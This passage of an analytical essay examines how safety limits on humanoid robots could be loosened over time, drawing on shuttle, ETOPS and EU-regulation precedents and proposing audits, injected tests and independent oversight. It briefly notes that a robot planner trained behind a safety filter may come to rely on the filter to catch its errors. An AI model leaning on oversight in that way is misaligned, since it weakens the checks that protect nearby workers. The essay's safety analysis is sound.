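4. Nobody notices the margin shrinking.
5. No outside body restores the original limits.

### Stops cost money

Agility's own sales argument supports this claim. Diez argued that nobody could put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needed plexiglass walls around it. In 2025 the company had revenue of about $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million, so it needs larger deployments, which depend on robots that keep working.

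The time lost to a stop depends on what happens next. If the robot waits a minute and then resumes by itself, one false stop every ten hours takes up less than 0.2% of its time, and hardly anyone would challenge the safety department over that. At one stop every ten minutes, the robot loses a tenth of its working day. The pressure to relax the limits should therefore be strongest in crowded places, where false stops are probably most frequent and people are most exposed.

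Stopping a legged robot is not always harmless. A conventional arm can cut power to its motors and stay where it is, but a balancing robot that did so would fall over. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, Digit therefore makes a category 1 stop, in which the motors keep their power until the robot has come to rest safely. An engineer could reasonably want fewer sudden stops near people for safety's sake. Even the engineer proposing such a change would then find it hard to tell whether it was meant to protect workers or to raise output.

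### Dangerous commands are rare

Nobody outside the companies knows how often a humanoid's planner would injure someone if nothing stopped it. Current evidence suggests that such injuries may not be rare. If Gruendel's account of the refrigerator and the kick is accurate, Figure had at least two serious near misses within about a year, with a much smaller fleet than it has now.

Frequent dangerous commands would weaken the case that limits would be relaxed gradually. Suppose the planner in a fleet of 1,000 robots issued one dangerous command per 10,000 hours instead of one per million. At 4,000 hours a year per robot, it would issue 400 a year. If the company loosened its limits until the filter missed 10% of them, it could expect 40 injuries a year. It would learn of its mistake almost immediately, because the chance of a month without an injury would be only 4%.

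The danger of slow erosion should therefore be greatest later, when planners have improved so much that whole quarters pass without a serious error. Homes may take longer than warehouses to reach that stage. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit lists children, pets, clutter and half-hidden objects among the difficulties. Cass puts humanoids about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems companies use to learn from failures. iMerit has a commercial interest in that opinion, but the list of hazards is hard to dispute.

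### Who sets the limits

In a conventional robot cell, the manufacturer supplies the arm, and an integrator or the factory itself chooses the protective distance. The factory loses money when the robot stops, and it also employs the people the robot might hit.

General-purpose robots may shift control towards the manufacturer, which trains the planner and distributes the updates. If the manufacturer leases robots or charges by the hour instead of selling them, it can also lose income each time a robot stops. Any home robot from Figure would probably be leased, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. A company that leases robots and controls their settings would have a financial reason to loosen their limits and the ability to do so.

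A manufacturer has a lot to lose from an injury too. Agility is going public, depends on one product line and advertises that product as safe around people. A serious injury at Toyota or Amazon could harm Agility far more than a few thousand hours of stops. This argument is fairly strong for a young company with nine customer sites. It weakens once a product is established, and further when the expected injury is years away.

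The workers near the robots have the most direct interest in the limits, but they don't necessarily want them tight. In the scenario, they preferred the looser setting because it removed an annoyance and they could not see the added risk.

### Whether anyone would notice

The shuttle's boosters came back with charred seals that engineers could photograph and measure. A robot that has operated for a year with a shorter protective distance shows no such damage, so a robot company could lose safety margin with even less warning than NASA had.

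A robot can record every command, every stop and every distance to a person. NASA had far less information about what happened inside the shuttle's booster joints during a flight. An engineer with a year of robot logs could plot how close the robots came to people each month and see the distance shrinking before anyone was hurt. This is the best reason to doubt that the loss of safety margin would go unnoticed, but it holds only if the company keeps the logs and gives somebody time to study them. Gruendel's complaint alleges that Figure had no incident-reporting system when he arrived in 2024.

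Limits can also change faster in a robot fleet. NASA reviewed each launch separately, so it had 24 occasions to reconsider the seals before Challenger was lost, while a robot company can change the limits on every robot in one night. The company can restore the old limits just as quickly, without the kind of hardware redesign that NASA's booster needed, so a mistake is easier to correct once someone has recognized it.

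The planner is the hardest part to monitor. The shuttle's boosters burned in much the same way on each flight, but a robot may receive a new planner every few weeks. If the new planner issues more dangerous commands, injuries will rise even though the filter beneath it and its settings have not changed. Training could make a planner's commands more dangerous. When a filter catches a planner's errors during training, the planner may never encounter their consequences and can come to depend on the filter to correct them.

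### Standards and certified controllers

The rules for industrial robots already make it harder to change a limit casually, because any change to an approved cell requires a new risk assessment.

Many robots also run their safety functions on a separate certified controller. Digit has one that meets performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Level d means that a safety function should fail dangerously less than once per million hours on average. An engineer who rewrites such a function normally must have it reassessed, which takes time and money and discourages small experiments.

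The rating covers how reliably the controller enforces a limit, not whether the limit is right. The same controller can enforce 2.0 metres or 1.36 metres equally well, and if the certificate covers a range of distances, changing the limit within that range may not require a new certificate. Certification therefore guards against changes to the code better than changes to the limits, and in the scenario the company changes only the limits.

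Balancing robots also lack a finished standard of their own. Agility proposed one for robots like Digit, and ISO has been developing it as ISO 25785-1. Koetsier reported in October 2026 that the standards for humanoids working without safety fences were far from ready, although companies expected to have such robots at work within 18 months. The first fleets may therefore start with limits the companies chose themselves. A later standard could set stricter limits, but its drafters might also adopt the industry's existing practice.

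### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers software changes much more directly than the directive did.

Under the regulation, the manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine's own learning may change the settings in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration. It must also keep a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour, records of how its safety software made decisions must be kept for a year.

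Such logs would preserve the kind of dated evidence that investigators had to piece together from memos and slides after the shuttle accidents. But national authorities see the logs only after making a reasoned request, which they are most likely to do once something has gone wrong.

The regulation also has a rule on substantial modification. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it, including a new conformity assessment, with an exception for people who modify their own machine for private use. To count as substantial, a physical or digital change has to meet all of these conditions:

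- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- As a result, the machine needs new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

A shorter protective distance could easily fall outside this definition. Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot with a protective distance that can be set between 1.2 and 2.0 metres. A customer who reduces it from 2.0 to 1.36 metres increases the risk but hasn't made a substantial modification, because the manufacturer foresaw the change and nobody thinks the robot needs a new guard. The manufacturer would have had to justify the whole range in its original risk assessment, so the protection depends on how carefully it examined the lower end.

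The regulation requires an outside body to check that assessment when a safety function relies on self-evolving machine learning, but the manufacturer can usually assess a filter with fixed numbers itself. This is reasonable because simple filters are easier to verify, but the limits that are easiest to adjust may then get the least outside scrutiny.

The US has fewer safeguards that apply before an accident. Its workplace safety regulator, OSHA, has no standard specific to robots and relies on general duties that fall on employers, not robot makers. OSHA can fine a warehouse after an injury, but it cannot make a robot maker recall faulty software across a fleet, as NHTSA can with carmakers.

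The claim about outside bodies therefore holds better for humanoids in the US than for industrial robots in Europe. How well the European rules work will depend on whether anyone reads the logs.

### Three other ways it could go

Companies might relax the limits gradually, but they could also set them loosely from the first day, keep them strict, or loosen them until somebody is hurt and then tighten them again. The records of a fleet's settings would differ in each case.

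| History | What the settings would show | Evidence for it so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual relaxation | Small changes in one direction after quiet periods | Shuttle seals and foam; none yet from humanoids |
| Loose from the start | Little change, and a weak original justification | Uber's test cars; the allegations against Figure |
| Strict throughout | Few changes, each backed by new tests or sensors | Barriers around earlier Digits |
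| Cycles | Loosening, then abrupt tightening after an injury | The shuttle programme after each loss |

For a young company racing to market, loose limits from the start are at least as plausible as drift. Such a company has no long-standing baseline to drift from, and there is no finished standard for humanoids working without fences that could supply one. If Gruendel's allegations are true, they fit limits that were loose from the start better than they fit normalization. The alleged reasons for removing protections were speed, appearance and the close of a funding round, and in Kalil's account of the complaint, no one argues that a clean record had made the protections unnecessary. Monitoring for changes would not help much, because the settings might never change. Preventing loose initial limits would take an outside requirement that applied before the robots went to work.

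There is also some evidence that limits would stay strict. Agility kept earlier versions of its Digit robot behind barriers, even though this restricted what it could sell, and waited for a redesigned robot before removing them. Adcock says that Figure will sell to consumers only once it has proved safety and reliability. Industrial customers with their own safety departments may refuse a looser setting, and Bajrami and colleagues found that companies were reluctant to reopen a safety concept that had passed its acceptance test. But so far there are few sites, and engineers watch them closely. Keeping limits strict is harder across hundreds of sites when a planner has gone years without an obvious mistake.

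Cycles have the most support from history. NASA redesigned the joint after Challenger, Uber restored its protections after the death in Tempe, and OceanGate used all 18 bolts after the dome fell off. A cycle looks the same as a gradual relaxation until the first injury, so the size of a company's fleet may largely determine which one it experiences. In the earlier five-step example, a fleet of 10,000 robots with independent errors has about a 70% chance of having its first injury during the fourth or fifth step, which would probably interrupt the loosening. A fleet of 1,000 would probably complete all five steps without an injury.

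If many robots shared the same errors, this difference between large and small fleets would largely disappear, and the correction would come only after one bad update had hurt many people at once.

For the first humanoids that work without safety fences, loose initial limits followed by cycles of tightening and relaxation seem more likely than a long, gradual relaxation that goes unnoticed, because their planners probably still make too many mistakes for nobody to notice. Gradual relaxation becomes more likely as the planners improve, especially where one company builds the robots, earns money from every hour they work and controls the settings. Strict limits are most likely in European factories, where changing an approved robot cell already requires paperwork and where, from January 2027, new machines will have to log changes to their safety software.

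## Telling justified relaxation from erosion, and keeping limits in place

Some limits are stricter than they need to be, especially those that engineers chose before anyone had worked beside the robot. Whether loosening a limit is justified depends on the evidence behind the change, but a cut in the minimum distance from 2.0 metres to 1.6 looks the same in the settings file whether somebody measured the risk first or a site manager complained for long enough. In a well-documented example from aviation, regulators loosened a limit in steps and asked for measurements before the larger steps.

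### Twin-engine flights far from land

In 1953 US regulators barred airliners with fewer than four engines from flying more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport. DeSantis reports in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (2013) that piston engines of the time failed about once every 4,000 hours. Jet engines were far more reliable, and in the early 1980s Boeing asked the FAA to let twin-engine jets fly farther from airports. FAA head Lynn Helms said it would be "a cold day in hell" before that happened. He worried less about engine failures than about whether one engine could power the electrics, hydraulics and de-icing while also keeping the aircraft in the air. Boeing offered to add fire suppression in the cargo hold and an extra source of electrical power, which reportedly changed his mind.

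In 1977 the FAA had already allowed 75 minutes on some Caribbean routes, where the weather was mild and airports were plentiful. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes the numerical conditions attached to the larger steps.

| Limit | Introduced | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience required | Both engines failing (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
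| 60 minutes | 1953 | No threshold; piston engines had about 0.25 | None | Once in 8 million flight hours |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | About 0.05 at most | 250,000 engine-hours for the aircraft type, one year for the airline | Once in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 at most | Normally a further year at 120 minutes | Once in 420 million |

The last column is a rough calculation. If each engine fails r times an hour, a twin-engine aircraft loses one engine 2r times an hour. The probability that the other engine then fails during a diversion of T hours is about rT, so the aircraft loses both about 2r²T times an hour. This assumes that the failures are independent and that the aircraft is always as far from an airport as the rule permits. The permitted distance tripled, while the risk on those assumptions fell about fiftyfold.

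The FAA could judge whether a step was safe by counting single-engine shutdowns, without waiting for aircraft to ditch in the ocean. Even at the stricter rate, an aircraft type has about five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, which is enough to count, and their frequency helps to predict the much rarer loss of both engines. The engines had to improve before the FAA moved the limit. NASA's reviewers had no comparable threshold for the shuttle's seals, and they accepted more damage as more appeared.

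The FAA also continues to track each aircraft type's worldwide shutdown rate over the previous 12 months, and can withdraw an approval if the manufacturer's fixes don't bring a high rate down. For aircraft approved for up to 120 minutes, the maximum rate drops from 0.05 to 0.02 once airlines have made the required fixes, according to a reprint of the rule by CustomsMobile.

The outcome was good. Such flights grew from under 1,000 a month in 1985 to over 1,000 a day in 2004, while engine shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, half of what the FAA had once thought possible. In 2003 a Boeing 777 flew 177 minutes over the Pacific on one engine and landed safely in Hawaii. In DeSantis's view, no flight under these rules has been lost to a danger they were meant to address. This excludes several crashes blamed on other causes.

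Manufacturers pushed hard for the 180-minute limit. In January 1988 three Boeing 767s diverted within four days, two of them on extended flights, and the next month a new FAA head told staff to speed up the decision. An FAA-commissioned study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found no clear statement of how anyone was assessing the risk, and the agency at first resisted releasing it. But the thresholds still applied. American Airlines, the first to get 180-minute approval, had a shutdown rate of 0.019 on one of its two 767 models and no shutdowns on the other.

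The airlines also had their own financial reason to want fewer shutdowns. At a seminar in 1991, airline staff put the average cost of a shutdown at $850,000, more than a typical aircraft's yearly profit. A robot company has no similar incentive to keep its miss probability low, because a rise costs it nothing until someone is hurt.

Shutdown rates also don't measure the risk that a single cause will stop both engines. In August 2001, a fuel leak stopped both engines of a twin-engine airliner, which glided to an airport in the eastern Atlantic. No record of independent engine failures, however good, would have predicted that, just as a count of isolated planner errors would not predict a faulty update that reaches every robot at once. In response to the incident, the 2007 rule required a low-fuel warning in new designs.

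### Counting against the original limit

Denney and Pai propose a method for comparing a system with its approved baseline after people have started to relax it. Their example, which uses illustrative numbers, is the aircraft that steers itself along a runway by camera. One of its protections is meant to disengage the camera system when it becomes unreliable.

Before the aircraft enters service, the protection works in 24 of 32 tests. The method represents belief about the protection's true success rate as a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. The numbers of successes and failures determine the curve's shape. With 24 successes and 8 failures, the mean is 24/32, or 0.75.

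To free the runway sooner, the operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the camera system disengages. Over the next ten operations, the protection fails to meet its original requirement four times. Adding the six successes and four failures to the earlier counts gives 30 and 12, and the mean falls to 30/42, or 0.714. The same four events raise the estimate of how often the runway markings are hidden from 5% to 6.7%. With both changes, the modeled chance of leaving the runway rises from 1.60 to 2.39 per 100,000 operations.

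The *risk ratio* is the second figure divided by the first, here 1.49. The usual risk chart sorts events into broad categories, and this event stays in the "low" category. A reviewer who looked only at the category would miss the 49% increase in estimated risk.

Next, the operator also lets the aircraft stray further before emergency braking begins. The estimated chance of an aircraft leaving the runway rises to about 2.4 in 10,000 per operation, which is 15 times the approved baseline and breaches the safety target. Even then, there would be a 79% chance of completing 1,000 operations in a row without an aircraft leaving the runway. Denney and Pai suggest plotting the risk ratio over time so that reviewers can see the direction and speed of any drift.

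All of this depends on the rule that the measure "should not be modified" when the limit moves. Suppose a robot company cuts its protective distance from 2.0 metres to 1.6. A robot that keeps working 1.8 metres from a passer-by now violates only the old limit. If the company counts only violations of the new limit, its figures will improve because the limit changed. To keep the old count going, the company could run a copy of the original filter in the background. The copy would log every command the original would have stopped, without blocking anything itself.

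The example also shows that ten operations provide little evidence. Denney and Pai set an alarm for more than two failures in ten, but a protection that still worked 75% of the time, with nothing relaxed, would have a 47% chance of setting it off. People would soon learn to ignore that alarm. The 71% estimate also includes the 32 earlier tests, which describe the protection before anyone loosened it. Without them, the estimate would be 60%.

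Another problem is that the six successes never tested the protection, because the example assumes the runway markings were hidden in only four of the ten operations. If only those four count, the protection failed every time, the mean drops to 0.667, and the risk ratio rises to roughly 1.7. A robot company would make the same mistake if it counted quiet hours as successes for its filter.

### What the timing of changes can reveal

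Such measurements can show how much margin a change used up, but not why the company made it. Barkett and colleagues suggest a test for the safety policies of AI companies. Revisions should follow new safety information if the company is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if it is normalizing deviance. They say the test only partly distinguishes the two, and they leave applying it to the published revisions for future work.

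A robot company's change log would suit the test well, because every change is dated. An auditor could compare the date of each change with the dates of brake tests, sensor upgrades, customer complaints and competitors' launches. The auditor would also need to know how common those events were, because if complaints about stops arrive every week, even a justified change will come soon after one.

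Barkett and colleagues expect normalization to make policies more permissive over time. They expect learning to qualify or strengthen the thresholds in those policies. For robots, the direction of a change is a poor guide on its own to whether it was justified, because better brakes or sensors can justify a looser limit. The limit for twin-engine jets also moved almost entirely toward looser values. Timing can mislead too, since the 180-minute rule followed both commercial pressure and better engine data. NASA raised the pressure of its leak test for a safety reason, but the test damaged the seals. The dates are most useful for choosing which changes to examine closely.

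### Testing the filter on purpose

The example fleet's planner issues only about four dangerous commands a year, too few to measure how reliably the filter blocks them, but engineers can add their own. Test software could insert a virtual person into a robot's sensor data, send the filter a command that would make the robot hit that person, and check the filter's output before it reaches the motors.

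If the company did this ten times a year on each of its 1,000 robots, it would run 10,000 tests a year. An increase in the miss probability from 0.1% to 1% would raise the number of misses from about one a month to about eight. Without the tests, the company would wait 25 years on average for a single injury with the 1% miss probability.

A test covers only the parts of a system between the point where the fault enters and the point where someone checks the result. The test just described would miss a dirty camera lens or worn brakes. Airport security uses both partial and complete tests, and the two kinds have given very different impressions of how well screening works.

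The partial test is threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the operator notices them. The added pictures resemble the extra targets that helped students find rare items in the search experiments. But in 2016 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that results were missing from the national database in every year it examined, partly because of incompatible software and because some airports had no automatic upload. In separate testimony, the GAO said that officials did not systematically analyse the results for national trends. It later marked its recommendation on reporting as carried out.

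In the complete test, undercover staff carry mock weapons and explosives through a checkpoint. Screeners missed them more than 95% of the time in an investigation published in 2015, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Johnson Touts Improvements at TSA, But Problems Persist*. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a member read out the inspector general's findings from further tests that September. The inspector general blamed human error, but also technology and procedures, whose faults projected images could not have revealed.

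A weakness can also remain unfixed after it is found. Inspectors formally submitted nine weaknesses that they had found through covert tests from 2015 onwards. Defense Daily reported that the agency's process for dealing with them had resolved none by September 2018.

Chemical plants rely on a similar practice, the proof test, in which technicians trigger a valve or alarm to see whether it still works. If a part breaks λ times an hour and technicians test it every T hours, it is out of order about λT/2 of the time. With two breakdowns per million hours and a yearly test, that is 0.9%. If the test can detect only 90% of possible faults and the rest stay hidden for the part's 15-year life, the average rises to 2.1%, and the hidden faults account for nearly two-thirds of it.

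Proof tests can also disable the equipment they test. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank and exploded, injuring 43 people. The tank's gauge had stuck, and its backup switch did not work. The switch's test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and nobody had fitted one.

Injected faults share the main weakness of proof tests, which is that they cover only the failures someone imagined. Two Boeing aircraft illustrate this. Boeing wanted the 777 to fly 180-minute routes from its first day in service, so the FAA let the company replace the 250,000 hours of experience with tests. These included 3,000 start-to-stop cycles on an engine and eight three-hour diversions with only one engine running. Boeing also had to show that the design avoided the causes of shutdowns on earlier aircraft. This approach worked well for jet engines, whose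 failures engineers had studied for decades.

The 787, which Boeing also designed for long routes over water, had a new kind of battery. Boeing had predicted that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, two batteries failed and regulators grounded the model.

A robot company can reduce this weakness, but not remove it, by adding every real near miss to its test library, paying outsiders to write new tests, and keeping some tests secret from the engineers who tune the filter. The variety of the tests also matters more than their number, because 10,000 tests built from 50 situations are closer to 50 independent trials than to 10,000.

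### Waivers that expire

A loosened limit tends to stay loose because someone has to decide to restore it. An expiry date makes restoration the default. A robot fleet's software could enforce the date by returning the robots from a trial setting of 1.6 metres to 2.0 metres after three months, unless somebody submits new evidence.

Without such dates, waivers can go unreviewed for years. When Columbia was lost, NASA's shuttle programme had more than 3,000 waivers for critical parts, and the accident board found that more than a third had not been reviewed in ten years.

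But waivers that expire can become routine too. Mulloy's six waivers of the O-ring launch constraint each covered a single flight, and all rested on much the same argument. An expiry date is therefore useful only if renewal requires new evidence, such as test results under the looser setting, rather than just another quarter without incidents.

Reviews also take time. Suppose a company has 300 open waivers that expire every quarter, and a proper review of each takes two working days. That is 2,400 days of work a year, or about 11 full-time reviewers. A company with three reviewers would have to approve most renewals unread or let the original limits return. If their return would suddenly double the number of stops at 30 sites, the company would be strongly tempted to approve the renewals unread. It would do better to grant fewer waivers, so that its reviewers have time to review each one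 properly.

### Who has to prove what

The manufacturers and airlines that wanted a looser limit for twin-engine flights had to show it was safe. NASA reversed that burden of proof the night before Challenger's launch, when Thiokol's engineers had to prove that flying was dangerous. Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to release systems in stages, with positive evidence of safety before each stage. They argue that a company repeats NASA's reversal if release is the default and only evidence of failure can stop it.

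In a robot company, an engineer proposing a shorter distance would have to show that the probability of a miss stays below an approved figure. The engineer can use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how many tests this takes. The company should set the figure and define a miss before anyone sees the results.

Definitions matter because people argue about what to count once the count has consequences. Airlines disputed what the FAA should treat as an engine shutdown. The FAA decided to include brief shutdowns in which the pilot switches an engine off and on again, even if it then runs normally. It does not count an engine that keeps running but produces too little thrust to be useful, although that could be just as dangerous far from land. NASA went further and decided that a cracked turbine blade was not a failure.

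Strict thresholds can also be unfair to small operators. An airline with ten twin-engine aircraft might log 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown puts it above a limit of 0.01 per 1,000 hours. Even if its engines' underlying shutdown rate were exactly at the limit, the airline would have a 52% chance of exceeding it in a given year. The FAA therefore looks into the causes before taking action and won't revoke an approval over the rate alone. That is sensible, but it reintroduces judgement, which pressure can influence.

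Tightening a limit should require less proof than loosening it, but it should still require some, because safety measures can cause harm. NASA's leak test did, and a balancing robot may fall if it stops suddenly.

### An authority that does not answer for output

These rules will all fail if the person who applies them also has to meet the production target. Challenger's investigators recommended a safety office with authority across NASA. The agency created one at headquarters, but the safety staff at its centres still got their funding from the programmes they were checking. Gregory and colleagues note that the scale of the reforms after Challenger led people to expect fewer accidents, or none.

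After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the safety requirements, approve every waiver, get its funding directly from headquarters, and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA set one up under its chief engineer, but within about two years replaced it with an arrangement that works through the engineering and safety departments at its centres.

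Its biggest test came in 2006. On the first flight after Columbia, in July 2005, the fuel tank had again shed a large piece of foam. NASA stopped flying for a year and removed the part responsible. Before the next launch, the chief engineer and the head of safety formally recommended waiting until engineers had redesigned another part that might shed foam. The NASA administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the heat shield was damaged. The flight went well.

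This was an improvement on 1986, when the officials responsible for the launch never heard that Thiokol had objected. Griffin knew about the objections, answered them and took public responsibility. But the safety officials could only advise him, and he was also responsible for finishing the space station. The shuttle landed safely, but that doesn't show that his decision was right.

The later record can't settle whether the reforms worked, either. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew. At its earlier loss rate of 2 in 113 flights, it would have had a 68% chance of doing so anyway.

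A robot company could give one safety engineer the only key that can authorize new filter settings. That protects the limits only if the engineer is harder to fire than OceanGate's director of engineering was. An outside authority is harder to remove, though the FAA's experience in 1988 suggests that the industry can still pressure its regulator. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies answer safety objections in writing and pass them up through a separate chain of command, which would at least leave a record for later reviewers.

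### Reporting to outsiders

When companies report to an outside body, it can compare them and see trends that no single company could. The FAA's worldwide rate of engine shutdowns can show such trends because the world fleet has enough shutdowns to measure, while a small airline may go years without one. Norway's offshore safety regulator collects valve and detector test results from oil and gas operators every year and publishes the failure rates. A regulator or insurer could collect similar data on robot filters, including the settings in use, the results of injected tests, and the stops that prevented an injury. The EU's new logging rules don't require companies to share such data routinely.

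Barkett and colleagues point to two models from aviation. The NTSB investigates independently of the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes anonymous reports of mistakes and near misses without assigning blame, which encourages people to report things a regulator would otherwise never hear about. Anonymous reports can't reliably show how often these events happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

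Companies may also define events differently. California required firms testing self-driving cars to report each year how often the automated system disengaged, but the firms interpreted "disengagement" differently, so their figures were hard to compare.

If companies reported only the number of filter interventions, and regulators or customers treated a high count as a sign of danger, a company could improve its figures by loosening the filter. To prevent this, the reports would need to include every command that a copy of the original filter would have stopped, whether or not the current one did.
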